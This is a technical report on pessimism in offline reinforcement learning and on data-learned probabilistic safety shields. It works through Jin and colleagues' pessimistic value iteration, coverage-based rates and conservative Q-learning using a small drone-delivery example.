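# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and in safety shields learned from data

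## Background: learning from a fixed dataset and blocking unsafe actions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make sequences of decisions from the rewards that follow them, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of records of past decisions and their outcomes. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give medicine as an example. Treatment histories of real patients already exist, but letting a half-trained program treat new patients to collect more data would be unacceptable.

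Any fixed dataset covers some situations or actions poorly. Many offline methods respond with pessimism, which *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) describes as choosing the policy that does best in the worst possible world. In practice, this means giving low values to actions with little data behind them. Safety shields, which keep an agent from taking actions above a stated level of risk, can be similarly cautious. A shield that has to estimate those risks from data may block any action it cannot show to be safe. Both forms of caution do no harm on some datasets but rule out good behaviour on others. Distinguishing these cases requires a few definitions, and one small example can illustrate most of them.

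### A Markov decision process

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability T(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) illustrates shielding with a drone that carries parcels between buildings. This section uses a smaller version of this example with invented numbers. The drone starts at a depot and can go round the buildings to an open yard, fly through a narrow gap, or fly over the roofs. From the yard it can cross to the customer or wait. The reward is 10 for a delivery, -10 for a crash, and 0 for every other move. A delivery or a crash ends the flight.

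| State and action | What can happen | Value | Chance of a safe delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, go round | yard, for certain | 7.68 | 0.98 |
| Depot, gap | customer 0.90, crash 0.10 | 8.00 | 0.90 |
| Depot, roofs | customer 0.60, crash 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| Yard, cross | customer 0.98, crash 0.02 | 9.60 | 0.98 |
| Yard, wait | yard, for certain | 7.68 | 0.98 |

A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. Its value is the expected sum of the rewards to come, where a reward t steps away counts only γ^t times its size. The discount factor γ is 0.8 here, so a late delivery is worth less than a prompt one. The value column comes from the Bellman backup, which works out the value of an action from the values of the states it leads to:

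Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σ T(s′|s,a) · V(s′), where V(s′) is the largest Q(s′,a′) over the actions a′.

Crossing from the yard is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 = 9.6. Going round earns no immediate reward and leads to the yard, so it is worth 0.8 × 9.6 = 7.68. Flying the gap is worth slightly more, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the best policy by reward flies the gap. An algorithm that knows the probabilities but not the values can start from any guess and repeat the backup in every state. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ.

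### Learning from records, with no chance to test a guess

An offline learner does not know T. It has a dataset of transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The policy that collected the dataset is called the behaviour policy. The dataset count n(s,a) is the number of times action a occurs in state s. Suppose the drone's former pilots logged 1,000 flights, 900 round the buildings and 100 through the gap, and always crossed the yard immediately. Then n(depot, go round) = 900, n(depot, gap) = 100 and n(yard, cross) = 900. Flying over the roofs and waiting in the yard are unvisited pairs, meaning their count is zero.

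The obvious method is to replace each probability with its observed frequency and run the backup on the result. This works fairly well for the gap, but there is no observed frequency for the roofs. The backup still needs a value for them because it takes the maximum over every action. In a table, that value may be whatever the programmer initialized it to; in a neural network, it is extrapolated from other states and actions. Suppose the network assigns 9 to the roofs, when their true value is 2. If 9 is the highest value at the depot, the learned policy flies over the roofs, and the backup carries the error to any state that leads to the depot. This happens because taking a maximum passes on overestimates and hides underestimates. If the network had assigned −5 instead, the policy would have been no worse, because the maximum would have come from another action.

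A little data does not fix this. A single recorded flight over the roofs succeeds with probability 0.6, and if it does, the route's estimated value is 10, higher than that of either well-tested route. After 100 flights, the estimate for the gap has a standard error of only 0.6 around its true value of 8. Estimates vary more when there are fewer trials, so a poor action is more likely to rank first by luck.

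The frequency-based model in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) assigns zero probability to every transition from an unvisited state-action pair, so the pair's value is just its immediate reward. When every step has a negative reward, this can make an untried action look better than the alternatives because the penalties for later steps are left out.

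An online agent would fly over the roofs, crash a few times and revise its estimate. Offline, as Levine and colleagues explain, nothing corrects the inflated value, and the errors accumulate from one round of training to the next. They reproduce a 2019 experiment in which an actor-critic method designed for online use learned a simulated running task from fixed data. Its real return first rose, then fell sharply with further training, and larger datasets generally did not prevent the fall. They also note, however, that standard methods can do very well when the behaviour policy picks actions uniformly at random, since no action is then missing from the data. In the newest statement of the theory, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) still attribute the difficulty to limited coverage and a mismatch between the data and the policy one wants to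 learn.

### Shields and safety specifications

One way to discourage crashes is to penalize them in the reward. A shield instead keeps safety separate from the reward and blocks unsafe actions. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, aiming to restrict the agent as little as possible. Their shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions or checks the action the agent chooses and replaces it if it is forbidden.

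The safety specification defines what counts as safe. Designers usually write it in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The formula G ¬unsafe means "never reach an unsafe state", where G stands for "always". The formula ¬unsafe U goal means "avoid unsafe states until the goal", where U stands for "until", and it also requires the agent to reach the goal. A drone that waits in the yard forever satisfies the first formula but violates the second. Only the first is a safety formula as *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the term, because every violation of a safety formula must show up after finitely many steps, and no finite period of waiting proves that the parcel will never arrive. Galesloot and colleagues build their offline shield on the second formula.

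Early shields ruled out every risk. This is often too strict, because sensor failures and wind can make some risk unavoidable, so a probabilistic shield allows a probability of violation up to a risk threshold θ. Let P(s,a) be the highest probability of satisfying the specification after taking action a in state s and acting as safely as possible from then on. In state s, the shield allows every action with P(s,a) ≥ 1 − θ. Computing P takes the same form as a Bellman backup, with 1 at the goal, 0 at unsafe states, and no reward or discount. The last column of the drone's table lists the resulting values. At the depot, the only allowed action with θ = 0.05 is to go round, while raising θ to 0.1 also allows the gap, which narrowly meets the threshold.

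Checking each action separately gives a weaker guarantee than checking the whole policy. The shield always allows the drone to wait in the yard, because the drone could still cross afterwards, but a policy that always waits never delivers. Koenighofer and colleagues knowingly accept this weakness. The alternative is to track the risks already taken, which tends to forbid more actions and is harder to compute.

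All of this assumes that the numbers in the table are known. Classical shielding requires a known safety-relevant model, which is an MDP that contains everything bearing on safety. The model can omit details that the specification does not mention, such as the parcel's destination. Errors in the model can make the shield incorrect. Galesloot and colleagues call the assumption of a known model generally unrealistic, and their work, like most of the work on shields discussed below, starts from data.

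### From counts to intervals

Suppose an outcome has true probability p, and n independent trials give it the frequency p̂. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|p̂ − p| ≤ sqrt(log(2/δ) / (2n)),

where log is the natural logarithm. For δ = 0.05 the half-width is 0.43 after 10 trials, 0.14 after 100 and 0.043 after 1,000, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data. With n = 0 the formula gives no bound at all, and the interval is everything from 0 to 1.

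A shield needs all its intervals to hold at once. The usual method is the union bound, which splits the permitted error δ among all the transitions. This widens the intervals less than one might expect because δ appears inside a logarithm. With 100 trials and δ = 0.1, the half-width for a single transition is 0.12; splitting δ among a million transitions widens it to 0.29. These calculations assume independent trials, partly for convenience. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, point out that records from one trajectory depend on one another, and that treating them as independent is a standard simplification.

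Hoeffding's bound is also loose when p is close to 0 or 1, where safety probabilities tend to lie. Suppose 882 of the drone's 900 yard crossings succeeded, a frequency of 0.98. With δ = 0.05 for this one interval, Hoeffding's bound gives a lower end of 0.935. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, is based on the exact distribution of the count and has a lower end of about 0.968. If the required probability is 0.95, a shield that uses the lower end forbids the crossing under Hoeffding's bound but allows it under Clopper–Pearson.

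An interval MDP specifies an interval for each transition probability instead of an exact value. It represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities lie inside the intervals and sum to one. A robust shield judges each action by the worst case among these MDPs, while an optimistic shield uses the best case. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which an action's risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. The robust shield blocks the action, and the optimistic shield allows it.

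Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues both make the known-graph assumption that the designer knows which states can follow each action, but not how often they do. If the graph shows that waiting leads only back to the yard, the probability of that transition is 1, and the shield needs no data on waiting, even though the pilots never waited. A learner that used only counts would treat waiting as no less uncertain than flying over the roofs. Without the graph, 900 trips round the buildings without a crash cannot rule out a rare one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume a smallest probability that any real transition can have, so that enough trials without a crash do rule one out.

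### Coverage, and what "harmless" means

Coverage is how well the data represent the states and actions that a given policy would visit, so the same dataset can cover one policy well and another not at all. Buckman and colleagues show that a learner with no protection against overestimation may need data informative about every policy, since it might overestimate the value of any of them. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to offline theory, illustrates how demanding this requirement is with the example of Go, where almost every combination of state and action is reachable by some policy.

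Single-policy coverage requires only that the data represent one good policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines its usual measure, C*, as the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the good policy visits a pair to how often the behaviour policy does. If the good policy flies through the gap on every flight and the pilots did so on one flight in ten, C* is 10. For a policy that flies over the roofs, the ratio is infinite because the pilots never flew there.

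In the rest of this report, a restriction is harmless if it leaves a near-optimal policy available and the learner chooses one. For a shield, near-optimal means close in return to the best policy that meets the specification. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues formalize the first condition by requiring that, for every policy that meets the specification, the shield permit some policy whose return is at most ε lower. The second condition is needed because value pessimism, which ranks actions by a low estimate of their future reward, can lead the learner to pass over the best action even when no action is forbidden.

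With θ = 0.05, even a shield with perfect knowledge blocks the gap and lowers the drone's value from 8 to 7.68. That loss comes from the specification and does not count as harm. A shield built on Hoeffding intervals does cause harm when it also blocks the yard crossing, which is actually safe enough, and leaves the drone with no route that the shield can certify.

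## The case for choosing by lower confidence bounds

In the drone example, a single lucky flight over the roofs could outrank two well-tested routes because the learner compared its estimates as though they were equally reliable. A simple correction is to subtract an allowance for error from each estimate, larger where there are fewer records, and then pick the action with the highest result. That result is a lower confidence bound, meaning the true value is probably no lower. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, built a general algorithm called pessimistic value iteration on this rule and proved a limit on how much reward it can lose.

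### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues consider tasks that last a fixed number of steps H, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and no discounting. From step h onwards, a policy can therefore earn at most H − h + 1. The algorithm starts at the last step, after which there is nothing left to earn, and works backwards. At each step h:

1. It estimates the Bellman backup of every state-action pair, using the data and the values V̂ that it has already computed for step h + 1.
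2. It subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a) from each estimate.
3. It truncates the result, raising anything negative to 0 and lowering anything above H − h + 1 to that maximum. This gives Q̂(s,a).
4. In each state, it makes the policy take the action with the highest Q̂ and records that number as V̂(s).
5. It moves back one step and repeats.

Jin and colleagues require the penalty Γ(s,a) to be at least as large as the error in the estimated backup, with probability at least 1 − ξ, for all state-action pairs and all steps at once. This is weaker than requiring an accurate model of the environment, because the bound has to hold only for the V̂ that the algorithm uses. Online algorithms often add a similar quantity to their estimates as a bonus, to make the agent try unfamiliar actions. The offline algorithm subtracts it instead, because an offline learner cannot try actions.

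When the states and actions fit in a table, Hoeffding's inequality suggests a penalty of the form

Γ(s,a) = c · H · sqrt(log(HSA/δ) / n(s,a)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and c is a constant. The factor H appears because the future reward can vary by up to H, and the logarithm comes from the union bound. For an unvisited pair the formula would divide by zero. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, use a penalty of order H/√n and replace n with 1 in this case. The penalty then wipes out anything the action could earn, and truncation leaves it with a value of 0, the lowest any action can have.

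In the drone example, let a delivery count as 1 and everything else as 0, with no discount and each flight ending after two moves. The true values at the depot are then the chances of a safe delivery, which are 0.98 for going round, 0.90 for the gap and 0.60 for the roofs. Suppose the pilots' records match these frequencies exactly and the penalty is 1.5/√n, which is Hoeffding's half-width for an error probability of about 0.02 per pair. Crossing the yard has 900 records, so its value is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93. Going round leads to the yard and also has 900 records, so its value is 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88. The gap has 100 records and gets 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75, while the roofs get 0. The learner therefore goes round, which is the right choice. A single successful flight over the roofs would not change this, because the penalty of 1.5 would exceed the estimate of 1.

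The rule can also choose the worse route. Suppose the pilots had flown the gap 900 times and gone round only 25 times, with 24 successful crossings. The rule would then give crossing the yard a value of 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66, going round 0.36 and the gap 0.85, so the learner would fly the gap and lose 0.08.

### Three sources of loss

To see what the penalty achieves in general, Jin and colleagues split the loss of any offline learner into three parts. Write BV̂ for the true backup of V̂, and define the error at each pair as

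ι(s,a) = BV̂(s,a) − Q̂(s,a),

so that ι is positive where the learner's estimate is too low and negative where it is too high. Let π̂ be the learned policy and π\* the optimal one, and let E_π denote the average over the paths that a policy π would really follow. The loss of π̂ compared with π\* is then exactly

−Σ E_π̂[ι] + Σ E_π\*[ι] + Σ E_π\*[Q̂(s,π\*) − Q̂(s,π̂)],

where each sum runs over the H steps.

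Jin and colleagues call the first term spurious correlation. It adds up the overestimates along the path of the learned policy. The learner chose this policy using the same estimates, and by favouring high estimates it also favours overestimates. If the policy and the errors were independent, unbiased estimates would make the term zero on average. The middle term, intrinsic uncertainty, adds up the underestimates along the optimal path, which does not depend on the data. The last term, the optimisation error, cannot be positive if π̂ is greedy, because a greedy policy picks the action with the highest Q̂ in every state.

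A multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and one decision, can show how large the spurious correlation can be. Jin and colleagues give each action, or arm, a payoff with normally distributed noise of variance 1, so an arm's average over n trials has variance 1/n. Suppose there are 100 worthless arms with a true mean of 0, each tried once, and one good arm with a true mean of 1, tried 10,000 times. The highest of the 100 worthless arms' averages is, on average, about 2.5. A greedy learner therefore picks a worthless arm almost every time, even though nearly all of its data come from the good one. A penalty of about 4.1/√n is at least as large as the error in every arm's average with probability 0.95. This penalty subtracts 4.1 from each worthless arm's average and only 0.04 from the good arm's.

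Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that the greedy choice can fail even with a large dataset if most of the data come from one arm. For every dataset size from 500 upwards, they construct a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 in which the best arm supplies at least 91% of the data, yet the greedy choice earns almost 0.3 less than the best arm on average.

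### Why the penalty removes the spurious correlation

The proof is short. Suppose the penalties are valid, so that no estimated backup is off by more than Γ. After the subtraction, every estimate is at or below the true backup BV̂. Truncation cannot lift it above BV̂, because BV̂ itself lies between 0 and H − h + 1. Hence ι is never negative. In the other direction, an estimate can start at most Γ too low and then lose another Γ to the penalty. Truncation cannot lower it further, since it is already below the maximum. Therefore

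0 ≤ ι(s,a) ≤ 2Γ(s,a) for every pair.

Since ι is never negative, the spurious correlation is at most zero. The greedy choice takes care of the optimisation error, and only the intrinsic uncertainty remains. This gives Theorem 4.2 of Jin and colleagues: with probability at least 1 − ξ,

loss of π̂ ≤ 2 · Σ E_π\*[Γ(s,a)].

The loss is at most twice the expected total penalty along the optimal policy's path. State-action pairs off that path do not affect the bound, however poorly the data cover them. The method's main attraction is that the learner gets this benefit without knowing which path is optimal. With the original drone data, the bound is 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2 and the actual loss is zero. With the reversed data, the bound is 2 × (0.30 + 0.30) = 1.2, which guarantees nothing because no policy can lose more than 1.

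The proof never uses the optimality of π\*. Any other policy π can take its place, because a greedy learner also has a nonpositive optimisation error against π. The learned policy therefore earns at least as much as any policy π, minus twice the total penalty along π's path. Rashidinejad and colleagues also state their versions for arbitrary comparison policies. With the reversed drone data, the learner has no useful guarantee relative to going round, but it is sure to come within 0.1 of the value of going through the gap. The comparison policy can also be the behaviour policy, which the data usually cover well. The learner can do much better than the behaviour policy if the data contain a good path among many bad ones.

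Pessimism also helps anyone deciding whether to deploy the learned policy. When the penalties are valid, V̂ at the starting state is a lower bound on the policy's true value. A greedy learner's estimate of its own performance has no such guarantee, and the bandit above shows how inflated it can be.

The theorem's only requirement on the data is that they come from the MDP in question, so that each reward and next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. The people collecting the data may choose actions however they like and may change their methods along the way. The requirement can still fail in practice. If the pilots flew the gap only in calm weather and the records omit the wind, the gap's success rate is misleading, and a penalty based on counts will not reveal the problem.

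### Large state spaces

Most problems are too large for a table of counts. Jin and colleagues also study linear MDPs, in which a known list of d features, φ(s,a), describes each pair, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in these features. The algorithm estimates the backup by ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large coefficients. The penalty becomes

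Γ(s,a) = β · sqrt(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)), with Λ = I + Σ φφᵀ,

where the sum runs over the recorded pairs at that step and β is of order dH, up to a logarithm. The matrix Λ plays the part of the counts. If every pair has a feature of its own, Λ has the entries n(s,a) + 1 on its diagonal, and the penalty is β/√(n + 1). If pairs share features, an unvisited pair can have a small penalty because similar pairs are in the data. That is useful if the linear model is correct, and the guarantee assumes that it is.

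Corollary 4.5 turns this into a rate. Suppose the dataset contains K trajectories and that, in every direction of feature space the optimal policy uses, it holds at least a fixed fraction of the information that K runs of the optimal policy would provide. Then, with high probability, the loss is at most of order

d^(3/2) · H² / √K,

up to a logarithm, so halving the loss takes about four times as many trajectories. The result needs no coverage in directions that the optimal policy does not use. Jin and colleagues extend the method to kernel regression, which allows infinitely many features. For neural networks, a penalty that provably covers the error is much harder to find, and practical methods such as conservative Q-learning lower the values of unsupported actions by other means.

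### The lower bound and the "best effort" claim

Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the intrinsic uncertainty on every problem. In their example, only the first action matters. It leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step or to a state that gives none, and the agent stays in whichever state it reaches until the end. Two of the actions have unknown chances of reaching the good state, and every other action has the same chance as the worse of these two. To choose well, a learner has to work out from a limited number of trials which of the two has the higher chance, and a wrong choice lowers its expected reward at every remaining step.

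From this they derive a minimax lower bound, which is a limit on how well any algorithm can do on the problem that is hardest for it. For every algorithm, there is a linear MDP and a way of collecting data for which the ratio

loss / Σ E_π\*[sqrt(φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ)]

averages at least some fixed constant. The denominator is the sum in the upper bound without the factor 2β.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the learned policy is the "best effort" possible with the given dataset, as no other policy can do better, but this is too strong if taken literally. The lower bound concerns the worst case, so it rules out an algorithm that improves on this sum by more than a constant factor on every linear MDP, but another algorithm may well do better on a particular dataset. With the reversed drone data, a greedy learner would have done better, because it would have compared 0.96 with 0.90 and gone round. The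 upper and lower bounds also differ by a factor of order β, which is already about 100 times a constant with ten features and ten steps.

### Single-policy coverage and the rates it gives

Theorem 4.2 expresses the loss in terms of penalties, which a learner can calculate only after seeing the data. Rashidinejad and colleagues use the single-policy coverage coefficient C\*, taken for the optimal policy, to predict the loss from how the data were collected. If going round is optimal and the pilots did so on 900 of 1,000 flights, C\* is 1.11. With the reversed data, it is 37.

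The link between C\* and the penalties takes one line. Let d\*(s,a) be the optimal policy's visit frequency and N the number of recorded transitions. Then n(s,a) is roughly at least N·d\*(s,a)/C\*, so the average of 1/√n along the optimal path is at most

Σ d\* · sqrt(C\* / (N·d\*)) = sqrt(C\*/N) · Σ √d\* ≤ sqrt(S·C\*/N).

The last step applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the S state-action pairs that a deterministic optimal policy can visit. The resulting bound depends on the number of actions only through logarithms, so adding a thousand actions that the optimal policy never takes barely loosens it.

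The table gives the rates that Rashidinejad and colleagues prove, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. A contextual bandit is a bandit with several states, or contexts, in which the action does not affect the next state. For MDPs with a discount factor γ, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) replaces H.

| Problem | Lower-bound rule loses at most | Worst-case loss of any rule is at least |
|---|---|---|
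| Bandit, C\* ≥ 2 | √(C\*/N) | √(C\*/N) |
| Bandit, C\* between 1 and 2 | √(C\*/N) | exponentially small in N |
| Contextual bandit, two or more contexts | √(S(C\*−1)/N) + S/N | √(S(C\*−1)/N) + S/N |
| MDP, any C\* | √(SC\*/((1−γ)⁵N)) | √(S(C\*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |
| MDP, C\* within about 1/N of 1 | S/((1−γ)⁴N) | √(S(C\*−1)/((1−γ)³N)) + S/((1−γ)²N) |

The second row shows a weakness of pessimism. If C\* is below 2, the best arm accounts for more than half of the data in expectation. When this is known in advance, a learner can ignore the rewards and imitate the arm that the behaviour policy played most. For C\* = 1.5, imitation fails with a probability of at most exp(−0.059·N), which is less than 0.00001 after 200 trials, whereas the guarantee for the lower-bound rule shrinks only like 1/√N. Rashidinejad and colleagues also prove that no single penalty is optimal both at C\* = 1.5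 and at C\* = 6. A very large penalty makes the rule pick the most-played arm, and a very small one makes it greedy. For C\* above 2, imitation can fail completely, because the most-played arm may be a bad one.

This exception holds only when there is a single context. With more contexts and a C\* of 1.2, for example, the behaviour policy can prefer a wrong action in about a fifth of them, so a learner that copies the most-played action in each context can lose at least 0.2 however much data it has. The lower-bound rule is optimal here for every C\*, up to logarithmic factors, and does not require knowing C\*. When nearly all the data come from an expert, the expert's action has a much smaller penalty than the other actions, so the rule imitates the expert. The remaining S/N term comes from rare contexts in which the best action never appears in the data.

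For MDPs, Rashidinejad and colleagues conjecture that the rule is optimal for every C\*, but their upper bound does not quite match the lower bound when C\* is only moderately above 1. It contains C\* where the lower bound contains C\* − 1. How much these results favour pessimism also depends on the class of problems, because they concern the worst case over problems with a given C\*. Over all bandits with the same counts, greedy and even optimistic rules are minimax optimal too.

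### Closing the gap in the horizon

The powers of 1 − γ in the table look like a technicality, but they are not a small matter. At γ = 0.99, the difference between the fifth and the third power is a factor of 10,000 in the amount of data. Li, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed it. They prove that a version of pessimistic value iteration comes within ε of the optimum with a number of transitions of order

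S·C\* / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

up to logarithms, and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

One of the two lost factors of 1/(1 − γ) came from the earlier analysis, which split the data into separate batches for each round of the algorithm in order to keep the errors independent. Li and colleagues use all the data in every round and handle the dependence in the proof. The other factor came from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest possible spread of outcomes. They use a penalty based on Bernstein's inequality, which depends on the variance actually observed:

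Γ(s,a) ≈ sqrt(Var(V̂) · log / n(s,a)) + log / ((1 − γ)·n(s,a)).

Here "log" stands for a logarithmic factor, and Var(V̂) is the variance of the next state's estimated value. The method caps the penalty at about 1/(1 − γ), the largest possible value, and sets negative values to 0. For the drone, going round always leads to the yard, so the variance is zero and only the second term remains. That term shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. A crossing that succeeds 98% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.14, while Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes 0.5.

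Earlier algorithms reached the same rate only once the dataset was very large. For one of them, designed for tasks with H steps, the threshold was of order H⁹·S·C\*, or a billion times S·C\* when H is 10. The result of Li and colleagues has no such threshold. It also holds when the dataset contains far fewer than S²A transitions, where S²A is the number of transition probabilities in the model, so the learner can choose well even when its model of the environment as a whole is poor.

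They also replace C\* with a smaller coefficient that caps the optimal policy's frequency at any pair at 1/S. A pair that the optimal policy visits half the time therefore need not make up a comparable share of the data.

These results describe how the need for data grows. A practitioner can't use them to decide how much to collect, because the explicit constant that Li and colleagues give for their upper bound is about three million, which they describe as conservative.

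Instead of subtracting a penalty, an algorithm can take the worst case over a set of statistically plausible transition models, much as a robust shield does with its intervals. *Achieving the Asymptotically Minimax Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this approach is also minimax optimal as the amount of data grows.

### Bounds for individual problems, and missing coverage

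A worst-case rate can be far too gloomy about an ordinary problem. C\* is a maximum, so one badly covered pair sets it for the whole dataset even if the optimal policy hardly ever goes there. Yin and Wang prove a bound that adds up the contributions of the individual pairs instead. For K trajectories of H steps, its main term is

Σ d\*(s,a) · sqrt(Var(r + V\*) / (K · d_b(s,a))),

where d_b is the behaviour policy's visit frequency, V\* is the optimal value of the next state, and the sum runs over all steps and all covered pairs. A pair contributes a lot only if the optimal policy visits it often, its outcome is uncertain and the data contain few examples of it. If the environment is deterministic, the variances vanish and the loss shrinks like 1/K. If only a few steps involve chance, only those steps contribute to the main term.

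In the worst case, the bound implies that about H³·S·C\*/ε² trajectories are enough. This agrees with the H⁴ factor in Li and colleagues' result for tasks with H steps, because they count single transitions and each trajectory has H of them.

Yin and Wang call their bound near-optimal for individual problems and support this with a lower bound of the same form. The two bounds match less closely than this description suggests, because the lower bound has an extra factor of H/d_min in the denominator under the square root, and d_min, the smallest positive visit frequency in the data, can be tiny. They attribute the factor to the proof technique and say that the upper bound may be far from optimal for fully deterministic environments.

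All the rates so far assume that the behaviour policy sometimes takes each action the optimal policy needs. Yin and Wang also study what can be guaranteed without this assumption, as when a clumsy doctor gives every patient the same treatment. They use an imaginary MDP in which any state-action pair missing from the data leads to a dead end with no further reward. The loss then has two parts. One is the estimation error on the covered pairs, which shrinks as before. The other is the expected number of steps left from the first time the optimal policy takes an action missing from the data, including that step. Each of these steps could have earned up to 1, but the learner counts it as 0.

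This second part is never more than H, and it is zero if the data cover the optimal policy. The corresponding bound from Jin and colleagues can grow like H², which is more than any policy can lose. But collecting more data from the same behaviour policy does not reduce this part. If the roofs were the safest route, with a success rate of 0.99, the drone would still go round them after a million flights by pilots who never tried them, and its success rate would stay 0.01 below the best possible.

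## The case for penalising or excluding actions the data do not support

The penalty in pessimistic value iteration depends on a count, or on a feature matrix that serves the same purpose. If the state is a camera image or a list of a robot's joint angles, almost every recorded state occurs exactly once, so counts are of little use. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), introduced by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, does not need counts. It adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the learner favours and raises the values of actions in the data. Adding the term to a standard algorithm takes about 20 lines of code, and CQL is still widely used. *ANCHOR* (2026), a recent method for moving from offline to online learning, builds on it. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*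 (2026) calls conservatism the field's dominant design principle and traces it to the assumption that the learned policy will be deployed directly, with no later chance to correct it.

### How conservative Q-learning works

CQL chooses the value function Q that minimises

α · (E_μ[Q(s,a)] − E_β[Q(s,a)]) + ½ · E_D[(Q(s,a) − B̂Q(s,a))²].

Both averages in the first part use states from the dataset D. E_β is over actions from the behaviour policy β, and E_μ is over actions from μ, the policy being penalised, which is usually the learned policy or a close approximation to it. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. The second part is the usual training error, the squared gap between Q and its estimated Bellman backup B̂Q, averaged over D.

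When states and actions fit in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives the solution for each pair:

Q(s,a) = B̂Q(s,a) − α · (μ(a|s)/β(a|s) − 1).

The value falls if μ takes the action more often than the behaviour policy did, and rises if μ takes it less often. Some values can therefore end up too high. Averaged over μ's own choices, however, the drop is α times

Σ μ(μ/β − 1) = Σ (μ − β)²/β,

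which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree. CQL therefore gives a low estimate of what the policy earns without giving a low estimate for every action. Leaving out the E_β term would produce a lower bound for every pair, but a much looser one. On one simulated dataset, Kumar and colleagues found that the full loss underestimated the learned policy's return by 43 and the version without the term underestimated it by 151.

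Sampling error can push the estimates back up, so α has to be large enough to outweigh it. For a learned policy π, Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimated value is a lower bound with high probability if, in every recorded state,

α > C · R_max / ((1 − γ) · √n(s)) ÷ Σ π(π/β − 1),

where n(s) is the number of records of the state, R_max is the largest possible reward and C is a constant that depends on the noise. The required α shrinks as the data grow, and without sampling error any positive α will do. If π matches the behaviour policy in some state, the divisor is zero and no α is large enough, because CQL then applies no penalty there. The proof also assumes that the behaviour policy has tried every action in every recorded state, so it does not cover unvisited pairs.

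Kumar and colleagues show that choosing the policy with the highest CQL value amounts to maximising

J(π) − α/(1 − γ) · E[Σ π(π/β − 1)],

where J(π) is the return that the dataset's observed frequencies predict for π, and the average is over the states that π would visit under those frequencies. The sum is a measure of how far π departs from the behaviour policy, known in statistics as the chi-squared divergence.

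*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes CQL as an implicit version of the penalty Γ that adapts to the data, but it adapts only to the proportions of actions in the data. Doubling every count leaves β, and therefore the CQL penalty, unchanged, while a penalty of the form 1/√n shrinks by about 30%. With a fixed α, the penalty on a rarely chosen action never disappears, however much data is collected.

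### A good action that the behaviour policy rarely took

Suppose there is one state and one decision. Action A is worth 0.6 and action B is worth 1.0, and the behaviour policy chose A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time. Let p be the probability that the learned policy gives to B. With accurate estimates, the CQL objective is

0.6 + 0.4p − α · (p − 0.05)²/0.0475,

which is largest at p = 0.05 + 0.0095/α, or at p = 1 if that is smaller.

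At α = 0.05, the optimum takes the better action, B, only 24% of the time and earns 0.696 on average, whereas always taking B would earn 1.0. The formula does not include the size of the dataset, so the result is the same with a thousand records or a billion. At α = 0.01 or less, the optimum always takes B. In general, with two actions, the optimum always takes the better one only if α is at most half the difference in value times the behaviour policy's probability of taking that action. If the behaviour policy had chosen B once in 200 times, the limit on α would be ten times lower, at 0.001.

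By contrast, a lower confidence bound with the 1.5/√n penalty used earlier for the drone would rank B first once the dataset held about 170 records, including eight or nine of B.

The CQL optimum at α = 0.05 also shows how the bound works. It values B at 0.81 and A at 0.61. The value for A is slightly too high, but the average over the policy's choices is 0.658, below the true 0.696. The policy also beats the behaviour policy, which earns 0.62. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy is at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy, and better for a suitable α. The guarantee for pessimistic value iteration is stronger, because it compares the learned policy with every policy that the data cover well.

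The numbers depend on the version of CQL. A common variant penalises a soft maximum over all actions, log Σ exp Q. In this example, a learner that used this variant and then acted greedily would take B if α were below about 0.042 and A if it were above, again regardless of the size of the dataset.

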